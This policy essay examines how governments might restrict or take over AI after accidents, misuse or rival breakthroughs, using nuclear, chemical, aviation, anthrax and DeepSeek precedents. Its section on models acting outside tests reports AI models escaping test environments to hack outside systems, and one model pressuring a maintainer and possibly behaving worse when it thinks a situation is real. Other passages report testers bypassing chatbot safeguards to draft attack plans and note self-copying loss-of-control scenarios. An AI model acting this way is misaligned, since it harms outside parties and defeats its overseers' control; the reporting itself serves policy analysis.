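
Restriction makes sense if the fault lies in the technology, because a new owner would not fix it. Suppose a lab loses control of a model because nobody knows how to train one that reliably follows instructions. A government project using the same methods would have the same problem. An accident also involves no enemy, which weakens the case for building stronger models quickly. But officials may still worry that a rival will keep building them. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

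State control is easier to justify if a company ignored a danger it knew about. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People who blame competition for such decisions may want inspectors who can stop a training run, or officials who run the lab themselves. However, an agency that both built frontier AI and judged its safety would have a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress passed a law in 1974 to separate the two jobs.

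Many accidents lead to no major change. A company can blame an unusual test or say that it has already fixed the fault, and outsiders rarely have the data to check. Its customers would also notice immediately if a restriction took away a useful model, but nobody would see the accidents it prevented.

### Accidents in other technologies

Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have all had accidents that frightened the public. Governments also ran programs of their own that used related technology.

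| Accident | Harm | Main rules that followed | Related government programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States (1979) | Partial meltdown of a reactor; no known deaths | Pause of about a year in new operating licenses; stricter operator training and emergency planning | US nuclear tests continued; a weapons reactor restarted in 1985 |
| Bhopal, India (1984) | Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands and injured about half a million | Indian environmental and factory laws; US law on chemical emergencies and disclosure | US production of chemical weapons resumed in 1987 |
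| Chernobyl, Soviet Union (1986) | About 30 deaths within months, perhaps thousands later; more than 300,000 people relocated | Changes to Soviet reactors; treaties on notification and assistance; Italy gave up nuclear power | Soviet nuclear tests resumed in 1987; the US closed one weapons reactor |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Two crashes killed 346 people | US grounding for 20 months; law tightening oversight of aircraft approval | The US Air Force kept flying a tanker with related but differently built software |

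Governments tightened the rules after all four, but they usually restricted a particular design or practice rather than a whole technology. What happened next did not depend closely on the number of deaths. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet people often blame it for ending the growth of American nuclear power, while the chemical industry kept growing after Bhopal. But utilities had been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so Three Mile Island reinforced an existing decline.

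After the first 737 MAX crash, the American regulator had airlines add instructions to the flight manual for pilots whose plane wrongly pushed its nose down. It grounded the plane only after a second crash less than five months later, when many other countries had already done so. The repetition mattered because a second accident of the same kind left much less room to blame the pilots or the airline.

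None of these accidents led a government to take over a private company's work. India came closest in 1985, when parliament gave the government the sole right to represent Bhopal's victims in court. The government later settled for $470 million with Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant. The Soviet state already owned the Chernobyl reactor, but state ownership did not prevent the kind of concealment that people fear from companies. Soviet specialists had known of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design, and the operators had not received a proper warning.

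### Did military programs escape restriction?

Civilian restrictions mostly did not affect military programs. Six years after Three Mile Island, the US Energy Department restarted a South Carolina reactor to make plutonium for weapons. The agency that had tightened the rules for power plants had no authority over that reactor. Three years after Bhopal, the United States made new chemical weapons for the first time in 18 years to deter the Soviet Union from using its own.

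Chernobyl is a partial exception. The N Reactor in Washington State made both electricity and plutonium for weapons, and its core contained graphite, as Chernobyl's did. The Energy Department shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. The government already had plenty of plutonium, so it gave up little by closing the reactor. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and he extended the suspension after Chernobyl. But the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

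Military and civilian AI may be harder to separate because soldiers and civilians often use the same model. A ban on training more powerful models would affect both groups, while a ban on releasing them to the public would affect only civilians. The release ban might therefore appeal to officials who feared an accident but also wanted a military advantage. Ordinary customers would then face restrictions while the state decided who could use the best models.

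### Models that acted outside their tests

No AI accident in 2026 did harm on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl, but several labs reported that their models had gone beyond what developers intended. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

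In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute found that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so they may behave worse when they believe a situation is real.

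The institute ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave for ordinary customers. But because a government body was in charge of the test, the result weakens the argument that moving AI from companies to the state would prevent accidents.

The labs were divided over how to respond to the run of incidents. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted safety measures to catch up (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI. Trump went further, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", ABC News reported.

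### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

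The accord is voluntary. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it set no penalties or deadlines, and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. The accord mentions that laws might follow, but it gives officials less direct knowledge of a model than the early access that labs can offer under the June executive order, because the auditors report their findings to the company's board.

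The incidents probably shaped the accord, but the evidence does not show that they caused it. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which addresses what had gone wrong. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Johnson had announced the White House meeting in mid-September as a discussion of the companies' responsibility for safety and the government's role, if any.

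The text came from Zuckerberg, who had opposed a collective slowdown. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping on September 24. Stan reported that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Republicans had another reason to reassure voters, since data centers had become unpopular in many communities and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

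The incidents most likely added to the pressure for a response and led to the promise about hacking. The choice of self-regulation reflects what Trump and Johnson already wanted. Without the incidents, the administration might still have made a similar agreement, perhaps later.

Self-regulation after an accident can work under the right conditions. Nine months after Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and poor ratings could raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited much of the institute's success to the companies' fear that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, and to the federal regulator that backed the institute. AI companies may share that fear, but the accord provides no regulator that could close a lab.

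### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump told reporters on September 29 that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force he announced on October 4 had the broader task of coordinating federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

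The Force must also work with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups to address AI's security risks. Yet CISA had no visible role in the Force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The Force is a coordinating body and isn't building its own AI, so it falls well short of a state AGI program.

On December 3 the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White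 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The companies and officials had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke its promises, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

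The meeting took place a day after the NSA disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption. But the deadlines carry out promises from September, so the disclosure can have affected little more than their timing. The deadlines increase state control slightly, because officials can now hold the companies to specific dates. They slow AI development only if an auditor finds a serious problem and the company decides to stop.

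### Proposals for stronger restriction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would therefore both restrict AI and increase state control over it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objected that the bill would cover systems already in use. That month, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Trump, who has promised never to "stifle" the technology, could veto either measure.

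In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times reported that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll followed several of the disclosures, but one poll is not enough to establish that they changed anyone's mind. Support for a slowdown might also fall if people expected it to lead to job losses or help China.

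Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, so a binding compact would face American opposition.

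Governments may find it easier to agree on disclosure than on limits. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, and within five months of the accident, countries adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. In a step toward disclosure for AI, the United States and China agreed during Xi's September visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

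### Could governments still restrain AI after an accident?

People who expect an accident to lead to restraint often assume that governments will still be able to impose it, an assumption that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) challenges. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to superintelligence development.

Barnett begins with what a lasting limit would require. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Each country would have to let its rivals verify all this. Barnett then describes 15 developments that could make the plan costly or unworkable, rating five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult. They fall into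 four groups:

- Governments may lose track of chips because of smuggling, sales to many small buyers or secret stockpiles.
- Training may need much less compute. Estimates of how fast the requirement falls range from 3 to 60 times a year. If those rates held, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after about ten years at the slow rate or three at the fast one.
- A lab may train a model capable of catastrophe. Training takes thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove that a lab has deleted every copy.
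- Politics may become less favorable as people come to depend on AI, companies lobby against limits, or a war ends cooperation between the United States and China.

By this reasoning, a serious accident could come too late for restraint, or could itself make restraint impossible. For instance, if a dangerous model copied itself to computers around the world, a ban on new training would not remove it. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends that governments start tracking chips and AI capabilities now.

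The argument applies mainly to strict limits that rival countries can verify. Barnett accepts that such limits are less useful to a government that will accept less certainty. After an accident, an order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work if the model ran only on a company's servers, but the order could not stop a foreign lab or recall weights already downloaded. Estimates of training efficiency vary widely, so it is also hard to say how soon strict limits would stop being an option.

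Barnett's plan would require far more state control over AI than the United States has today, since officials would have to oversee data centers, chip sales and some research. Governments might still exempt themselves. Barnett warns that they could stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military data centers to inspectors. This would resemble the separate treatment of weapons reactors after Three Mile Island.

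Governments may also be unprepared for the first days of an accident. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) piloted a method for working out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, using scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a government could use a given capability in time and whether anything else could replace it. In their ratings, existing institutions could handle part of the response to biological threats and cyberattacks but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

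Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and relied on their own judgment rather than a large panel of experts. Still, one of their examples shows the practical difficulty. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, someone would have to notice, and an agency with the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down would have to take charge. A government without that power would have to rely on the companies' cooperation. It might then demand the power from Congress, and could keep it long after the incident ended.

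## What does the response to the 2001 anthrax letters suggest about AI misuse?

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government restricted who could possess dangerous pathogens but also paid for much more research on them. A biological attack planned with AI would raise a similar problem, because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps people build defenses. In the anthrax case, officials also made major decisions for years without knowing who the attacker was.

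### The letters and the investigation

The sender mailed two batches of letters from Princeton, New Jersey. The first, postmarked September 18, went to NBC News and the New York Post, and probably to a tabloid publisher in Florida. The second, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists at least 22 infections, half of them from inhaling the spores. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting center in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

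The letters carried Islamist slogans and the date of the September 11 attacks. Investigators considered whether a foreign state, a terrorist organization, a domestic group or a lone individual had sent them. Some politicians and journalists suspected Iraq, which had once made anthrax weapons. Their suspicion grew when news reports said the powder contained an additive linked to the Iraqi program. Scientific evidence later pointed away from Iraq, but an accusation before then could have led to retaliation against the wrong country.

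In 2007, after new genetic tests, the FBI traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. It had earlier investigated Steven Hatfill, a former researcher there, whom it eventually cleared. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

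The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source, but some of the matching mutations could have arisen independently. The council found no sign that anyone had deliberately added a silicon-based substance to help the powder spread. It did not review the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty. It could not determine how much skill the sender had needed, and estimated that preparing the spores could have taken from two days to several months.

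### Restriction and expansion together

Congress had begun to regulate dangerous pathogens before 2001. A 1996 law, which followed the Oklahoma City bombing, required health officials to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer between laboratories, but not their possession. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 then made it a crime for some foreigners, people with criminal records and certain others to transport or receive select agents. The act also made it a crime for anyone to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify.

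In June 2002 the Bioterrorism Act extended the controls to possession and use. Congress passed it almost unanimously, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*. Laboratories now had to register, write security plans, report any theft or loss immediately, and accept unannounced inspections. Everyone who wanted access needed an FBI background check. About 200 organizations destroyed or transferred their select agents rather than register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*.

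Meanwhile, federal spending on biological defense almost quadrupled in one fiscal year. The totals in the table come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and include military programs. Federal fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Main events |
|---|---|---|
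| 2001 | $1.3 billion | First letters, 12 days before the fiscal year ended |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | Second letters; USA PATRIOT Act; Bioterrorism Act |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | Department of Homeland Security opens; first grants for new high-containment laboratories |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | Project BioShield Act |
| 2005 | $9.5 billion | Final select agent rules; largest sum for BioShield |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | Law shielding makers of emergency drugs and vaccines from lawsuits |
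| 2007 | $6.2 billion | New agency, BARDA, to fund such drugs and vaccines |
| 2008 | $6.8 billion (requested) | FBI names Ivins as the sender |

The true starting point was probably lower, since the 2001 figure includes $175 million for the Postal Service that looks like emergency money. The health department's funding grew most, from $324 million in 2001 to almost $3 billion in 2002.

Project BioShield caused the peak in 2004 and 2005. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) explains that drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment that only the government was likely to buy, so Congress set aside $5.6 billion to guarantee a market. The Department of Homeland Security first had to decide that a pathogen posed a serious enough threat to the population. Health officials could then use the fund to develop and buy treatments for the national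 stockpile, according to *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*.

The government also paid for more high-containment laboratories, which use sealed rooms and controlled airflow to keep dangerous pathogens inside. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that existing and planned space at the highest safety level grew twelvefold between 2004 and 2009. The Army began a $683 million expansion of the laboratory where Ivins had worked. Two new national laboratories and 13 regional ones received federal money, but the institutions that won the grants would own and run them.

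State control therefore grew through licenses and funding, while ownership changed little. Of the 386 organizations registered to work with select agents in February 2009, 188 were universities or private bodies. In the terms used for AI, the government restricted and accelerated research at the same time. Researchers who met its conditions could get far more money than before, while everyone else lost access to the agents.

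### Did the expansion make the country safer?

Critics object that the government responded to a danger from laboratories by building more of them. By early 2009, 15,300 people had permission to handle select agents. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was one of the government's own experts, and the new background check probably would not have stopped him, because it screened mainly for criminal convictions and long involuntary commitments. Prosecutors suggested a motive connected to biodefense, arguing that Ivins's life's work seemed headed for failure unless something unexpected happened.

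Accidents added to the concern. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which enforces many of the rules, suspended Texas A&M University's work with select agents, reportedly in part because the university was slow to disclose that staff had been exposed. In 2014 the CDC stopped its own shipments of high-hazard material after staff may have been exposed to anthrax and bird flu, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO found that accidents were rare but that no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk of all the laboratories. It is therefore unclear whether tighter security at each site offset the risk from having more sites.

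Supporters of the expansion can point to its results. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield added 11 products to the national stockpile and that the federal government bought tens of millions of doses. Much of this capacity was later useful against natural disease. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA spent $959 million on developing antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. BARDA also helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines, and in 2022 health officials used a smallpox vaccine developed with biodefense money against mpox.

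The reply is convincing about public health, but it is harder to tell whether the country became better protected against an attack, because no large attack has tested its defenses. Sell and Watson calculated that only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion budgeted for civilian biodefense from 2001 to 2014 was for programs with no other purpose. The rest also served goals such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infection, and some of it might have been budgeted even without the letters. Watson and Watson (2017) also warned in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that many of the programs had lost significant funding over the previous decade.

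### The letters or September 11?

The first anthrax letters were mailed a week after September 11, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of the two attacks. Some of the growth in biodefense had begun before either attack. President Clinton reportedly pushed for a medical stockpile in 1998 after reading a novel about bioterrorism, and GAO's *Assessment of the Nation's Need Is Missing* dates the expansion of high-containment laboratories to the 1990s. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes preparedness spending as already rising when President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill in January 2002.

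The content of the response is better evidence of the letters' effect. The letters gave Congress a reason to regulate who kept anthrax and to buy new treatments for it, while the hijackings gave it little reason to do either. GAO attributes the recent growth in laboratories to the need for medical countermeasures after the letters. However, no large federal program followed an earlier biological attack in 1984, when members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. That attack killed nobody, which may also explain the difference.

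September 11 probably made Congress willing to spend very large sums on terrorism, and the letters led it to put much of the money into biology. If so, a small attack planned with AI might prompt a modest government response in a calm year but a very large one during a wider crisis. The letters killed only five people, yet they contributed to a much larger response than any major cyberattack before 2025 prompted.

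### What current models offer an attacker

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes the US government's most direct public test of AI and terrorism. In the spring, investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for bombings or attacks on the electrical grid, which took less than 12 hours with each model. Each model's safeguards activated at some point, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. None of the information was new, but the models compiled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

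The test did not involve biological or chemical weapons, and investigators ran it only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four companies told GAO they had since improved their safeguards. It is also unclear how much the models would add to what a determined person could find with a search engine, since a feasible plan does not guarantee a successful attack.

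Evidence on biology comes mostly from experts and AI companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test a model before release, was alarmed when it explained how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). AI companies replied that such answers did not contain enough information to cause real harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Relman and the companies could both be right, because an expert may see danger in an answer that a novice could not put into practice in a laboratory.

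AI agents may narrow that gap. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could begin to operate specialized biological software, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The researchers studied only first steps with the software and recommended testing the agents' design abilities next.

### What would carry over to an attack planned with AI

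After a biological attack planned with AI, a government could again both restrict access and fund defense. It might allow only registered researchers to use a model's most advanced biological abilities, much as it licenses work with anthrax. An attack could also help existing proposals become law. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bill introduced that month would make developers report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, CybersecAsia reported. Both proposals would increase state control without the government taking over AI developers.

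Officials might also restrict materials rather than models. AI industry leaders have asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for sequences that could help create a pathogen. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a government warning that AI may be able to design dangerous sequences that current screening would miss.

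In 2001 the government restricted anthrax but protected the mail, spending almost $1.3 billion on the Postal Service through 2005. Nearly all mail is harmless, and the country could not do without it. An AI model is like the mail in that most of its uses are harmless, but like anthrax in that an attack could depend on it. If officials thought an attacker had used a chatbot only for convenience, they would probably leave it on the market and strengthen other defenses. Proving that the attacker had depended on it could be difficult. The National Research Council had similar trouble determining how much skill the anthrax sender had needed.

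### What would not carry over

Models are much easier to copy than pathogens. Growing anthrax bacteria and preparing the spores takes equipment and training, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded model in minutes. Licensing would therefore do little to restrict open models. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models on terrorist misuse and found that open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request.

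Companies also lead AI development, so a new state AI laboratory would start far behind. The Army, by contrast, had studied biological weapons for decades before 2001 and already had one of the country's main anthrax laboratories. Officials could instead pay frontier labs for defensive work, as BioShield paid drug companies. But money alone would give officials less influence over AI labs, which have many other customers, than it did over those drug companies, which depended on the government as a buyer. Officials could build on the Commerce Department's testing agreements with the major labs, which cover biological and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

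As with cyberattacks, defenders may need the same models as attackers. Vaccine researchers also need dangerous pathogens, but few biologists work with anthrax, whereas many could use a capable model in ordinary research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had evaded its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. Strict limits might push such users toward open models. Generous exceptions would recreate the insider problem, because a trusted researcher could misuse a model as the FBI believes Ivins misused anthrax. However, the company might discover the plan earlier from its records of conversations.

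A chemical attack would probably give officials less reason to accelerate AI, because there would be no new vaccine to design. Dangerous chemicals might also be harder to restrict, since industry uses many of them in large quantities. Federal antiterrorism rules for chemical plants took effect only in 2007, and Congress let them lapse in 2023.

The anthrax response gives little reason to think that a similar attack would lead directly to a state AGI program. The government wanted particular drugs, vaccines and laboratories, and it could pay others to supply most of them. A president who wanted a state program after an AI-planned attack would have to argue that only the most capable general models, not specialized biological tools, could find treatments in time.

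## Did DeepSeek R1 show how Washington reacts to a rival's breakthrough?

A rival's breakthrough does no immediate harm, so a government reacts mainly to what it fears will come next. The best recent example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model on the market, on math and coding tests. Over the following year, Washington kept DeepSeek off many government devices, tightened and then loosened controls on one type of chip, and continued to help American AI companies without taking over any of them.

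### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. The company published R1's weights for anyone to download, and its price for online use was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version learned to reason without worked examples from people. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and software checked whether each final answer was correct. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. On a difficult American math competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This version tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training to produce R1.

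The cost surprised people more than the method. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It used H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with a similar model from Meta, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips. DeepSeek's result challenged the common American beliefs that frontier AI required enormous budgets and that chip controls would keep China well behind.

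DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and test runs, and because it was based on a rental price, it also left out the cost of building a data center and employing researchers. Many people took it for the cost of R1, but it covered only V3. In a revised paper published that September, DeepSeek put R1's own training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

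R1 was also weaker evidence against export controls than it first appeared. The Decoder reported that Nvidia had confirmed DeepSeek's H800 chips arrived before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

### The market fall and the first statements

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%. The company lost $589 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). American stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion (Nolan, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, 2025). Investors doubted that AI companies would still need so many expensive chips. V3's cost had been public for a month, so the fall was partly due to sudden attention to DeepSeek, whose app had just become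 the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

The week-old administration appeared as surprised as investors, according to Meyer (2025). Trump told House Republicans that evening that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also called it potentially positive, because American companies could get the same results for less money, and promised to "unleash our tech companies", Townhall reported. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that R1 vindicated Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the news to defend an existing policy.

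Members of Congress focused more on China. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasts Speaker Mike Johnson's criticism of Beijing with Trump's optimism. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China's, and the leaders of the House China committee asked the White House to consider restricting another Nvidia chip, the H20. Nobody prominent in the administration proposed replacing the American labs with a government project.

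### What followed over the next year

The table covers the main responses and whether they had begun before R1.

| Response | Under way before R1? | Did officials cite DeepSeek? | Effect on speed | State control over US labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device bans, from January 2025 | No, but TikTok bans were a model | Yes | Restricted a Chinese product | None |
| Bills in Congress, from January 2025 | Partly | Usually | Would restrict Chinese AI or chip exports | Little or none |
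| House China committee report, April | No | Yes, throughout | Urged restriction of exports | None |
| License requirement for H20 chips, April | Yes, in discussion | Not in the stated reason | Restricted China's AI | None, but more control over Nvidia's sales |
| Return of H20 sales, July and August | No | Not as the main reason | Eased the restriction | None, but a share of Nvidia's revenue |
| AI Action Plan, July | Yes, ordered before the market fall | Not as its reason | Acceleration | No takeover |
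| Genesis Mission, November | Partly | No | Acceleration | None |

The device bans were the clearest response to R1. Within days of the release, the Navy warned its members not to use DeepSeek. NASA also blocked it, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. Nobody could have planned these bans before the app became popular. But officials were worried about data reaching China, a worry they could have had about a mediocre chatbot too.

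A House bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices followed in February. It did not become law on its own that year, but the defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Hawley's much broader bill did not pass. Both bills would have limited dealings with a rival while leaving American companies in charge of their own research.

The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, 2025. The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and altered its answers to suit Communist Party propaganda. It also found that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to copy American systems, and that it appeared to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were restricted by then. The chip finding is less damning than it sounds,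 because a company can buy a chip legally before it is restricted.

The committee recommended stronger export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI. The second recommendation came closer than any other official reaction to treating R1 as a warning of something worse. The committee also announced an investigation of Nvidia, a chip supplier, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). That investigation could lead to more control over exports, but it is far from a plan to direct AI research.

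### The H20 decisions

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits. It was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training models but good at running them. R1 made that second ability more important, because a reasoning model uses a lot of compute each time it answers a question.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell H20s to China. Mintz (2025) notes that the restrictions, the first on Nvidia's exports under Trump, came at about the same time as the House report. The report can't have caused them, since Nvidia disclosed the requirement a day earlier. Officials had reportedly discussed limiting the H20 since the Biden administration, and the reason they gave Nvidia was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. R1 probably added urgency, because it strengthened the argument that China could do a lot with chips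 the rules still allowed, but it is unknown whether the requirement would have come later without R1.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to trade talks over rare earth minerals. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

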